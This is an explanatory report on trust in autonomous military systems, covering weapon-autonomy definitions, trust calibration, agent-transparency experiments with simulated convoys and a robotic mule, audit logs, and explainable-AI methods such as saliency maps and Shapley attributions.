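# Trusted autonomy in military systems: transparency, explainability and reliability, and the limits of technical solutions

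## What does it mean to trust an autonomous military system?

Trusted autonomy is a field of defence research about machines that act without step-by-step human control and the people who work with them. It aims for people to rely on such a machine as much as is justified, but no more. Governments are now reorganising around these machines. In October 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

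The US Army would like to run supply convoys with fewer soldiers, and researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied a design in which soldiers drive the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow. RAND estimated that this would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice (cited in Konaev, Huang and Chahal 2021, *Trusted Partners*). If the driver of the lead truck steers round a crater, she needs to know whether the truck behind her will follow her tracks, stop and wait, or work out its own route. If it stops, the convoy splits on a road where stopping is dangerous. *Trusted Partners* describes an engineering remedy called a what-if query, in which the soldier asks what the truck would do at an obstacle and gets an answer in language she uses herself. She still has to decide whether to drive on or keep watching the truck in her mirror.

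### Automation, autonomy and weapons

Much of the research on trust is older than trucks like these and deals with automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines automation broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes both autopilots and thermostats. Autonomy has no equally settled definition. In ordinary usage, an automated system follows a script, such as braking when the gap to the truck ahead falls below twenty metres, while an autonomous system works out how to reach a goal in situations for which nobody wrote a script. The distinction is blurred, and most real machines have some functions of each kind.

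The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role rather than by technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Suppose the Army mounts a gun on one of the uncrewed trucks. If a soldier in the lead truck drives it and fires the gun over a radio link, the truck is a remotely operated platform. If software finds and tracks possible targets but the soldier chooses which one to shoot, the weapon is semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop". If the software chooses and fires while the soldier watches and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is operator-supervised, or "human on the loop". If the gun, once switched on, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention, it is an autonomous weapon system, with the human "out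 of the loop". The department also counts the supervised gun as autonomous, because it can fire without the soldier's approval.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends on what counts as picking a target. A soldier picks a target by designating a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by setting the gun to fire at any tank of a certain model. In the second case the weapon is autonomous, however closely she watches it. The semi-autonomous category depends partly on how people behave. It includes fire-and-forget missiles, which home in after launch without further guidance from the crew, because crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

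Decision-support software recommends a target or an action and leaves the decision to a person. The directive covers only weapons, so a stand-alone program of this kind seems to fall outside it, as does the unarmed convoy truck. Yet an operator who must accept or override a ranked list of targets has much the same job whether the list comes from a semi-autonomous weapon or a laptop.

None of this vocabulary is universal. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same disagreement around the Pentagon's drive to put AI into weapons. The White House's June 2026 order on AI in the US military and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

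### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control the other party. Theorists disagree about whether willingness is already a step beyond an attitude, but for the driver in the convoy the two are nearly the same. She trusts a system if she is willing to depend on it when the outcome is uncertain and failure would matter. Trust requires risk, so she shows very little of it by letting the follower find its own way round a traffic cone on an empty training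 ground.

Reliance is what the operator then does, such as accepting a recommendation or taking over the controls. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because behaviour also depends on how busy the operator is, how well she thinks she can do the job by hand, and whether switching the automation on is worth the trouble. A crew may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Mayer and colleagues point out that people also cooperate with colleagues they do not trust when a powerful manager would punish betrayal, or when they have no alternative. Both conditions are common in an army. A soldier ordered to travel with uncrewed trucks relies on them whether or not she trusts them. How often a unit used a system is therefore poor evidence of how far the unit trusted it.

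Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a person or thing reasonable to depend on, whether or not anyone does. For people, Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposed qualities to three. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is good will towards the person who trusts, and integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. Because ability is specific to a domain, a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.

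Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition for a party that appears to act with volition, so the scheme doesn't transfer neatly to a truck. Lee and See instead use performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it as they intended; a follower truck designed for supply roads may be a poor choice in a city centre. In this scheme, purpose takes the place of benevolence in trust between people. Whether it can do so is one of the deeper disputes about military autonomy, since a soldier's trust in another soldier is moral as well as practical.

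A predictable machine is not necessarily trustworthy. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone can predict what he'll do, so nobody brings him bad news. A truck that stops for every plastic bag is just as predictable, but no driver would want to depend on it under fire.

### Why a learning system is hard to read

If the follower truck ran on hand-written rules, an engineer could find the line of code that made it stop. A neural network has no such line, only a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network takes in numbers from the camera. At each step it multiplies the numbers by others, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple cut-off and passes them on. The last step produces a score for, say, "obstacle".

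A training program, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs example after example through the network, and adjusts the weights each time so that the score moves a little closer to the right answer. A large network can have billions of weights. Anyone with the file can look at every one, but generally no single weight stands for "crater" or "tripwire". What the network has learned is spread across many weights, each of which contributes to many different judgements. Engineers call such a system a black box because it is hard to interpret, though the name is a little misleading, since every weight may be open to inspection.

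Training also explains why the behaviour of these systems can be hard to predict. It determines the scores only for situations like those in the examples. Many different settings of the weights would fit those examples about equally well but give different scores elsewhere, just as several smooth curves can pass through the same points on a graph and diverge beyond them. A network trained on pictures of dry roads in daylight will still score a picture of a burnt-out lorry in smoke, possibly with high confidence.

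Konaev and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but did badly when people behaved unexpectedly, such as by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. In war, opponents look for such weaknesses and can also create them. In one well-known demonstration, an algorithm classified an image of a turtle as a gun after pixel changes invisible to humans.

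Based on such evidence, Konaev and colleagues judged in 2021 that learning systems were largely unready for operations. The technology has improved greatly since then, and governments are no longer waiting to adopt it. In June 2026 the White House told agencies to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". More data and larger networks have widened the range of situations that a system can handle, but they do not show a commander in advance where that range ends.

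### What engineers try to build in

Transparency is the degree to which a system lets people see its state, goals, reasoning and predicted results. It is meant to help the driver who cannot tell what the truck behind her is about to do. A screen in her cab might show that the truck has detected the crater and will pass it on the left, with a predicted delay of forty seconds.

Explainability is how well a system, or a method that engineers apply to it, can give the reasons for a particular output in terms a person can use. It addresses the black box problem, where people can see what a system did, such as stopping a truck, but not why. A system can have either transparency or explainability without the other. For example, a screen may show the truck's whole plan while nobody, including its designers, can say why the network marked the road ahead as blocked.

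NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability of a system to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". A machine that often fails deserves little trust, however well it explains itself. The phrase "under given conditions" matters most, because a reliability figure for an autonomous truck tested on dry roads in daylight applies only to those conditions. Nobody can count the truck's failures, either, until someone has written down what it is required to do.

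The White House defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including those "outside intended operating conditions". These could include smoke or false lane markings that an enemy has painted on the road. The definition doesn't specify the level of performance or the circumstances, so calling a system robust means little until someone specifies both.

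The memorandum requires agencies' AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. That list does not include transparency or explainability, which the 2023 directive calls for in weapons.

### A hundred recommendations

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do in the situation at hand. This match is easy to misjudge. In a hypothetical case, a decision-support program gives an operator 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. She has therefore rejected 4 of the 80 right recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 5 percent, and followed 14 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 70 percent.

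An operator can know how reliable a program is overall and still be poor at telling which of its recommendations are wrong. Suppose she accepts 90 of every 100 recommendations from a program that is right 80 times in 100. That is a little generous but not reckless, and if a questionnaire asked how often she thinks the program is right, she might well give the correct figure. Yet she accepts 70 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 95 percent of the right ones.

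She lacks what Lee and See call resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They use a related term, specificity, for whether her trust follows the system's strengths and weaknesses across functions and over time, or settles on a single figure for the whole machine. Comparing her with three imaginary colleagues shows how little the average reveals. The last column is based on the generous assumption that an operator who overrides a wrong recommendation always does the right thing instead.

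| Operator | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator above | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Accepts only the right ones | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

The last two operators accept the same share of recommendations, and that share exactly equals the program's accuracy. One of them decides every case correctly, while the other makes more mistakes than a colleague who approves everything without looking. The operator in the example gets only two more decisions right per hundred by checking.

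The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. If the recommendations are targets, her four refusals are missed opportunities and her 14 wrong acceptances are strikes on the wrong people or things. Better engineering is appealing because it could reduce those strikes. If the program were right 95 times in 100 and her habits stayed the same, she would accept three or four wrong recommendations instead of 14, even though she would be no better at spotting them. But her habits might change, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong or to miss a problem because it gave no alert.

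Konaev and colleagues found that most defence research has set out to "build trust into the system". Engineers write qualities such as transparency and reliability into the requirements, design the machine to have them, and test whether it does. The reasoning is that if a machine has qualities that deserve trust, people should come to trust it.

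## How can a system show its operator what it is doing?

The most widely tested military scheme for deciding what belongs on an operator's screen comes from Jessie Chen's group at the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the scheme for "agents", a term that covers robots as well as software that plans and recommends. Its structure comes from Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with machines and had divided human situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a fighter pilot notices three enemy aircraft, works out what their positions mean, and predicts whether they will attack. Chen and colleagues asked what an agent's screen would have to show for the operator to do all three with the agent.

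### One truck, two routes

Suppose an uncrewed supply truck is driving to an outpost. The main road is shorter, but the truck's planning software proposes a 19-kilometre track that fords a river. The model sorts what the operator could see into three levels.

| Level | What it covers | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state and aims | Destination: outpost. Proposed route: river track, 19 km. Speed: 30 km/h. Fuel: 60%. |
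| 2 | Reasoning | Main road: crater reported at km 7, too wide to cross. River track: no known threats; ford within depth limit. |
| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | Arrival in 38 to 55 minutes. Fuel on arrival: about 35%, above reserve. Ford depth uncertain: last measured nine hours ago. |

Each level helps the operator catch a different mistake. With level 1, she might see that the truck is heading for the wrong outpost. With level 2, she can send the truck down the main road if she knows that engineers filled the crater this morning. With level 3, she can have the ford measured before the truck reaches it if she knows that it rained all night in the hills. With level 1 alone, she would see an odd detour and have to guess the reason.

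The levels of the transparency model are separate kinds of information, and a designer can leave one out, whereas Endsley's levels build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Nobody had tested that suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the field for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

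Chen and colleagues say that a good display should lower an operator's trust in an unreliable agent, so the model is not meant to make people trust machines more. They judge a display by whether operators accept correct recommendations (correct use) and reject wrong ones (correct rejection). They also list cases where the operator rightly overrides a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one, such as keeping the truck out of the flooded ford but sending it into the crater.

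### Putting uncertainty on a screen

Level 3 is the hardest to display. People misread extreme probabilities, and the scale affects how they read them. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same rise written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend ranges and pictures over single numbers. For example, a screen can draw a wide band around a path the truck may not follow exactly, or fade the icon of a hazard whose position is uncertain.

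They also advise military designers to state the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. The designers' choice of wording influences how much risk users take. In the psychological research they cite, people offered the same gamble play safe when it is described in terms of gains and take risks when it is described in terms of losses.

More detail can make a display harder to use. One design team combined five kinds of evidence about risk in a single icon made of coloured panels. Chen and colleagues thought operators would struggle to remember all the combinations and might confuse nearly identical icons.

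### Choosing plans and rerouting convoys

Two experiments measured how people used an agent's advice when some of it was wrong. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and an alternative. Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted.

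Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, put 60 people, with an average age of 21, in charge of a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one uncrewed ground vehicle and one drone. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 changes of route over three half-hour missions, and six of them were wrong. Messages from headquarters contained what the participants needed to spot the wrong ones, but they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions. The researchers split them into three groups of 20. One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and the last saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. (Three other recruits fell asleep during their sessions and did not count.)

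The table gives the rates of correct use and correct rejection. The rates for Mercado and colleagues come from Bhaskara's review, and the rates for Wright and colleagues are based on the average number of mistakes in each group.

| Experiment | Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| | Plus reasons | 87% | 67% |
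| | Plus uncertainty | 89% | 81% |
| Wright and colleagues | Notice only | 93% | 46% |
| | Plus reason | 91% | 81% |
| | Plus age of report | 94% | 56% |

When advice came without reasons, participants in both experiments did about as well as chance at spotting bad advice. Adding reasons helped in both, mostly with spotting bad advice. In the first experiment, someone who always took the agent's first choice would have been right in 62.5 percent of missions. The students were right in about 68 percent with the plan alone and 86 percent with the fullest display.

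Surprisingly, the last line of the table shows that adding the age of the report wiped out most of the benefit of giving a reason. Wright and colleagues offer two explanations, too much information and ambiguous information. Their measurements count against the first, because neither questionnaires nor eye-tracking showed a difference in overall workload between the groups. People who saw the age of the report described, if anything, less time pressure and frustration than those who saw the reason alone. Ambiguity fits better, since they weren't told whether a six-hour-old report of fog was a reason to ignore the fog.

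The extra information did not slow operators down. Decisions took about eight seconds in all three of Wright's groups, and Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload.

A rise in trust scores is weak evidence that a display works. In Wright's experiment, the group that made best use of RoboLeader also trusted it least, scoring 54 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 59 for the group that saw no reasons and 62 for the group that saw the age of the report. Only the gap between 54 and 62 was statistically significant. In Mercado's experiment, participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plainest, although the agent was wrong equally often with both.

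Reasons also help less when the operator can find the same information elsewhere. In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues marked known hazards on the alternative route as well as the original one. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people wrongly followed its advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. When shown reasons, people who had scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards machines did better than those who had scored high.

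Both experiments tested the display under favorable conditions. In Mercado's, every supporting fact on the screen was accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The RoboLeader simulation paused while people decided. Neither condition is likely in a war, where a sensor may report a passable ford that isn't there and the truck keeps moving while the operator decides.

### The robotic mule

The Army's "autonomous squad member" was a simulated robotic mule, a small ground vehicle that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Its screen had a map and, beside it, a panel of icons that a soldier could take in at a glance. The icons showed what the mule was doing, the main factor in its choice (saving time or fuel, for instance) and the predicted outcome.

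*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the main experiment. Each participant watched for threats while monitoring the mule, using four displays in turn: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. The researchers quizzed them during the task. Participants understood the mule's reasoning better when the display showed its predictions as well as its reasoning. They also forecast its actions more accurately and trusted it more, while their workload stayed the same. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation in trust.

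Participants had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment measured their understanding and trust but not whether they used the system correctly. An earlier study of a robot in simulated city streets, *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), found that more information helped people calibrate their trust without excess workload but did not improve their situation awareness.

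### Does showing uncertainty help?

Showing uncertainty raised correct rejections from 67 to 81 percent in Mercado's experiment. With the mule, it did not improve understanding, and trust fell slightly, but too little to count as a real change.

Mercado's fullest display combined predictions and uncertainty, so Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated them in a follow-up experiment. People again performed best when the display showed uncertainty, but this time they took longer to decide. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which describes the design of the interface, reports that users also seemed to find it less usable when it showed uncertainty. Bhaskara points out that this paper left out the statistics needed to judge how reliable the differences were.

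The most likely explanation is that showing uncertainty helps when it affects a choice the operator is about to make. Mercado's students had to pick a plan and had messages to check it against, so a warning about fog showed them where to look. People watching the mule had nothing to decide. The age of RoboLeader's reports did affect a decision, but the display did not show how. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in so many other ways that it remains a guess. If it is right, the truck at the ford should display "depth unknown since last night's rain; check before crossing" rather than "depth reading: nine hours old".

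### When the mule makes a mistake

In the last of the mule studies, participants watched soldiers and the robot move through a simulated training course. The soldiers always reacted correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted events and did the wrong thing. It always displayed its actions, the reasons for them and their predicted outcome, and in some trials it also displayed the underlying logic.

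Displaying more of the robot mule's reasoning did not restore the trust people lost when they saw it make an error. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who saw an error kept rating the mule as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes. Their ratings rose slowly, but they remained less sure of their own judgement of the mule for the rest of the trials. They also trusted it less than people who had never seen an error, and found it less likable, intelligent and safe. The fuller display raised trust only in how the mule gathered and filtered information.

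Someone who has just watched a robot blunder has good reason to trust it less, so the loss of trust does not by itself show that transparency failed. That depends on whether trust fell further than the error justified, which cannot be determined from the Army's account. The participants were also onlookers, with nothing to lose if the mule failed again. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that a better screen can make up for an unreliable machine.

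### Transparency in both directions

A machine that works with people also acts on assumptions about them. If the mule's software wrongly infers that soldiers who have sat down to rest are taking cover, it may drive off to hide. The mule's screen therefore showed what the software inferred the squad was doing, so that a soldier could notice the error.

Bhaskara describes a more extensive scheme proposed by the researcher Joseph Lyons, in which a robot would keep track of who is responsible for which task and monitor the operator for signs of distress or fatigue. If she seems overloaded, the robot could alert her, suggest that it take on more of the work, or take control itself if safety requires it. Taking control is the riskiest step because the software can misread her condition. An operator who loses control at the wrong moment needs to know at once that she has lost it and why.

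*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* adds two-way communication to the original model. The operator and the agent share their goals, reasoning and predictions with each other and revise their plans in response. For example, if the agent has planned around three constraints and the operator knows that one no longer applies, she can tell the agent to drop it. The idea was untested when it was proposed, and the mule's screen had no controls for giving such instructions.

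### One operator, many vehicles

Armed forces hope to have one person supervise many machines, but that person may not have time to review all the machines' suggestions. Wright's participants took about eight seconds over each suggestion. At that pace, fifteen vehicles that each made one suggestion every two minutes would take up all of an operator's time, leaving none for watching the road or answering the radio.

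One option is to put an agent, such as RoboLeader, between the operator and the vehicles. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* describes this design and another in which several agents divide the work, with one managing the vehicles and another handling the planning. Earlier RoboLeader studies found that the agent could reduce the operator's workload, but that giving it more autonomy encouraged automation bias and did not always improve the operator's awareness or performance.

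Another approach is to let the operator give orders at a higher level. In a Pentagon project called IMPACT, the operator calls a "play", a ready-made template such as a search of a road by two drones and a truck, and software chooses the specific vehicles and routes. Chen and colleagues suggest using the vehicles' icons to show some of the software's reasons, with larger icons for vehicles whose capabilities better suit the plan. If the nearest drone has a small icon, the operator can see at a glance why the software didn't choose it.

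The three-level model is harder to apply to swarms. In a typical swarm, each drone follows simple rules about its neighbours, and the group's movement emerges from many small adjustments. One drone may have turned left because the drone beside it did, but knowing this doesn't help the operator. The first and third levels still work for the group as a whole, since a screen can show the area searched, the number of drones lost and the time left to finish. The second level, reasoning, is harder to show because there may be no central plan. If several people share a swarm, designers also have to decide how much each of them should see of the others' tasks.

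In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as robots become more numerous and more autonomous, the human role shifts from control to command. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and how much risk is acceptable, then leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. In the truck example, this would change what the screen should show. An officer in charge of forty trucks needs to know whether the software has interpreted her orders correctly and which trucks can no longer carry them out, rather than the depth of every ford.

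Language models can also reduce clutter by letting the operator ask for what she wants to know. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggested a chat box in 2018, but warned that it would need either extensive operator training or software that was very good at understanding ordinary language. Such software now exists, and an operator can type "Why not the main road?" and get a fluent reply. But if the language model is separate from the route planner, its reply may sound plausible without giving the planner's actual reason. A safer design would have the model quote the planner's records, such as the crater report and its arrival time.

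### Records for investigators

If the truck enters the ford, stalls in deep water and blocks the crossing, an investigator who arrives a week later will need to reconstruct and check the decision to enter. Konaev and colleagues count this ability, called auditability, among the features that support trust.

To reconstruct the choice of route, she needs the sensor readings, map, crater report and old depth measurement that the planner had at the time, each with the time it was made and the time it reached the truck. She needs the exact version of the software, including the network's weights and settings, because an update may have changed its behaviour since then. She also needs the orders and limits in force, the routes the planner considered and how it scored them, and any random numbers it used, without which a rerun may give a different answer.

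The log must also record what the operator's screen displayed, what she did, and what the truck then did, all timed by synchronised clocks. If it records that the planner had flagged the ford as uncertain, but not whether the warning appeared on her screen, nobody can tell whether she ignored the warning or never saw it. The log has to survive the loss of the truck, and an enemy who captures the truck should not be able to read it.

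Almost none of this would help the operator in the eight seconds she has to decide. She needs the few facts that might change her decision, while the investigator needs everything that might have mattered, including facts that seemed trivial at the time. Seeing the age of a report seems to have made Wright's participants worse at spotting bad advice, yet an investigator could hardly do without that information. A single display for both purposes is likely to give the operator too much detail or the investigator too little evidence.

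Even a complete log may not explain a decision made by a planner that relies on a neural network. The investigator can replay the sensor data through the same weights and reproduce the network's rating of the ford as safe, without learning what in the image of the water led to that rating.

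## Can explanation methods show why a learning system made a decision?

Explainable AI is research on methods for finding the reasons behind a network's output. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, paid for much of the early work through a programme from 2017 to 2021.

DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can give a user the rationale for its decisions, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst. Older AI systems reasoned by explicit logical rules and could print out every step, but they were too brittle for the real world. Neural networks performed far better but produced no such record of their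 reasoning.

The agency set two kinds of task. In data analysis, software searches large amounts of video and flags clips, for example as showing two trucks being loaded. An analyst, who knows that such software raises many false alarms, decides whether to report each clip. In autonomy, an operator sends drones on simulated missions, reviews an explanation of what they did, and decides which jobs to give them next time.

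Eleven teams built systems, and each had to test its explanations on people. Some teams altered neural networks so that they learned features people could name. A Raytheon team matched individual units inside a network to concepts, so that its software could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Other teams used models that people could read from the start. Others varied a network's inputs and fitted a simpler model to the results, without looking inside it. A team at Rutgers University explained decisions by selecting informative examples from the training data.

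Any of these methods can produce a convincing explanation that is wrong about the network. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output.

### Heat maps

Suppose a network gives an aerial photograph a score of 0.90 for "tank". The simplest heat map, a gradient map, shows how much that score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate this for every pixel at once by working backwards through the network from the score to the image. It then colours the pixels that would change the score most. If most of the coloured pixels are in the snow around the vehicle, the developers may have trained the network on too many pictures of tanks in snow.

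A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the network's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the map highlights a turret, the network could be responding to the turret's shape, paint or shadow.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. Once every layer was randomized, nothing the network had learned remained, so a faithful map should have changed drastically. Gradient maps did change, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from one of the network's later layers. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative contributions on the way back to the image and so produces a crisper picture, stayed the same however many layers were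 randomized. These maps mostly trace the edges in the photograph, and a viewer could easily mistake a neat outline of a tank for an explanation of the network's decision.

In a second check, the researchers trained networks on randomly assigned labels, which left nothing real to learn. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks and that the rest produced similar-looking maps for trained and untrained networks. Whether a method passes can depend on how much change the tester demands. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a borderline method whose map of a bird grew noisier as the weights were scrambled but always kept the bird's outline.

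Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight the object that determined the answer. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as did the plain gradient. The 2018 check is therefore a minimum requirement. It can detect a map that does not depend on the network, but it cannot show which of two passing methods is better, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

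Testers still use heat maps. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues) describes an open-source toolkit for making them, which grew out of the DARPA programme. Their employer, the software company Kitware (2024), announced a $2.2 million Pentagon contract to continue developing explanation and robustness tools for testing AI. A tester can compare thousands of maps and look for a pattern such as the snow, which is safer than asking an operator to judge one strike from one map.

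### Sharing out the score

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known version uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The square bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from adding feature *i*, taken over all orderings.

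Suppose a target classifier uses two cues, engine heat and vehicle shape. It gives a score of 0.10 with neither cue, 0.40 with heat alone, 0.50 with shape alone and 0.90 with both. The cues can be added in two orders, and each cue's credit is the average amount it adds across them. Heat adds 0.30 when it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.40 when it comes second (from 0.50 to 0.90), so its credit is 0.35. Shape adds 0.40 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, so its credit is 0.45. The two credits sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

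The credits always add up this way, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But very different classifiers can produce the same credits, as a second invented classifier shows.

| Classifier | No cue | Heat alone | Shape alone | Both | Credit to heat | Credit to shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

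The second classifier's score stays low unless both cues are present. If an enemy crew hides its engine heat under thermal netting, the first classifier's score falls to 0.50 and the second's to 0.20. An operator could not tell from the credits that the classifiers differ in this way.

The credits also depend on what "no heat" means. A classifier needs a number for every input, so the engineer has to substitute one, perhaps the average temperature of the scene, and a different substitute gives different credits. The amount of computation is another difficulty. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so SHAP, the most widely used software for this, usually estimates the values instead of calculating all of them. A related method called LIME makes many small changes to an input, records the scores and fits a simple formula to them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and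 colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as simple models that predict how a complicated one behaves near a particular input. Neither has to resemble the complicated model's inner workings.

Now suppose the vehicle is an armoured ambulance built on the same hull as a troop carrier. Its engine is hot and its shape matches, so the classifier gives it 0.90, and the explanation method again credits 0.35 to heat and 0.45 to shape. The credits add up whether or not the score is correct. If none of the classifier's inputs register a red cross, no calculation from those inputs can reveal that the vehicle carries one. A commander also cannot learn from the credits whether nine out of ten vehicles that score 0.90 are targets, or whether anyone has tested the classifier in this weather.

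### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, and software usually searches for the smallest such change. If the classifier flags everything that scores above 0.70, one counterfactual is that a cold engine would have lowered the vehicle's score to 0.50, so the classifier would not have flagged it. People find this form natural, and anyone with access to the classifier can check the explanation by changing the input and running it again.

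A vision network's decisions are difficult to explain because the network takes in pixels, while people think in terms of objects. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on the DARPA programme, give the example in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* of a system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that it would have detected her in brighter clothes, but no single input stands for clothing, and changing pixels to draw conclusions about clothes can mislead. Their solution was to learn a separate causal model whose inputs were things people can name, though such a model can also be wrong.

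Another approach is to show people an altered image that the system would classify differently. *GANterfactual*, a medical project, used an image generator to alter chest X-rays that a network had classified, so that people could see what would have changed the diagnosis. A military version might redraw a vehicle until the classifier stopped flagging it. But if the new picture had a different hull, a different background and no gun, the viewer would not know which change mattered.

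Usually many changes would alter the decision, and the software has to choose which to show. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which some flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure is a sensible explanation. People make this choice easily because they know whose job it was to water the flowers. Druce and colleagues found no general way to automate this choice.

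### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. A decision tree for maintenance might call for grounding a drone if its motor temperature exceeds a set limit or its vibration has risen by a fifth since the last flight. An engineer can follow every branch by hand and dispute any of them.

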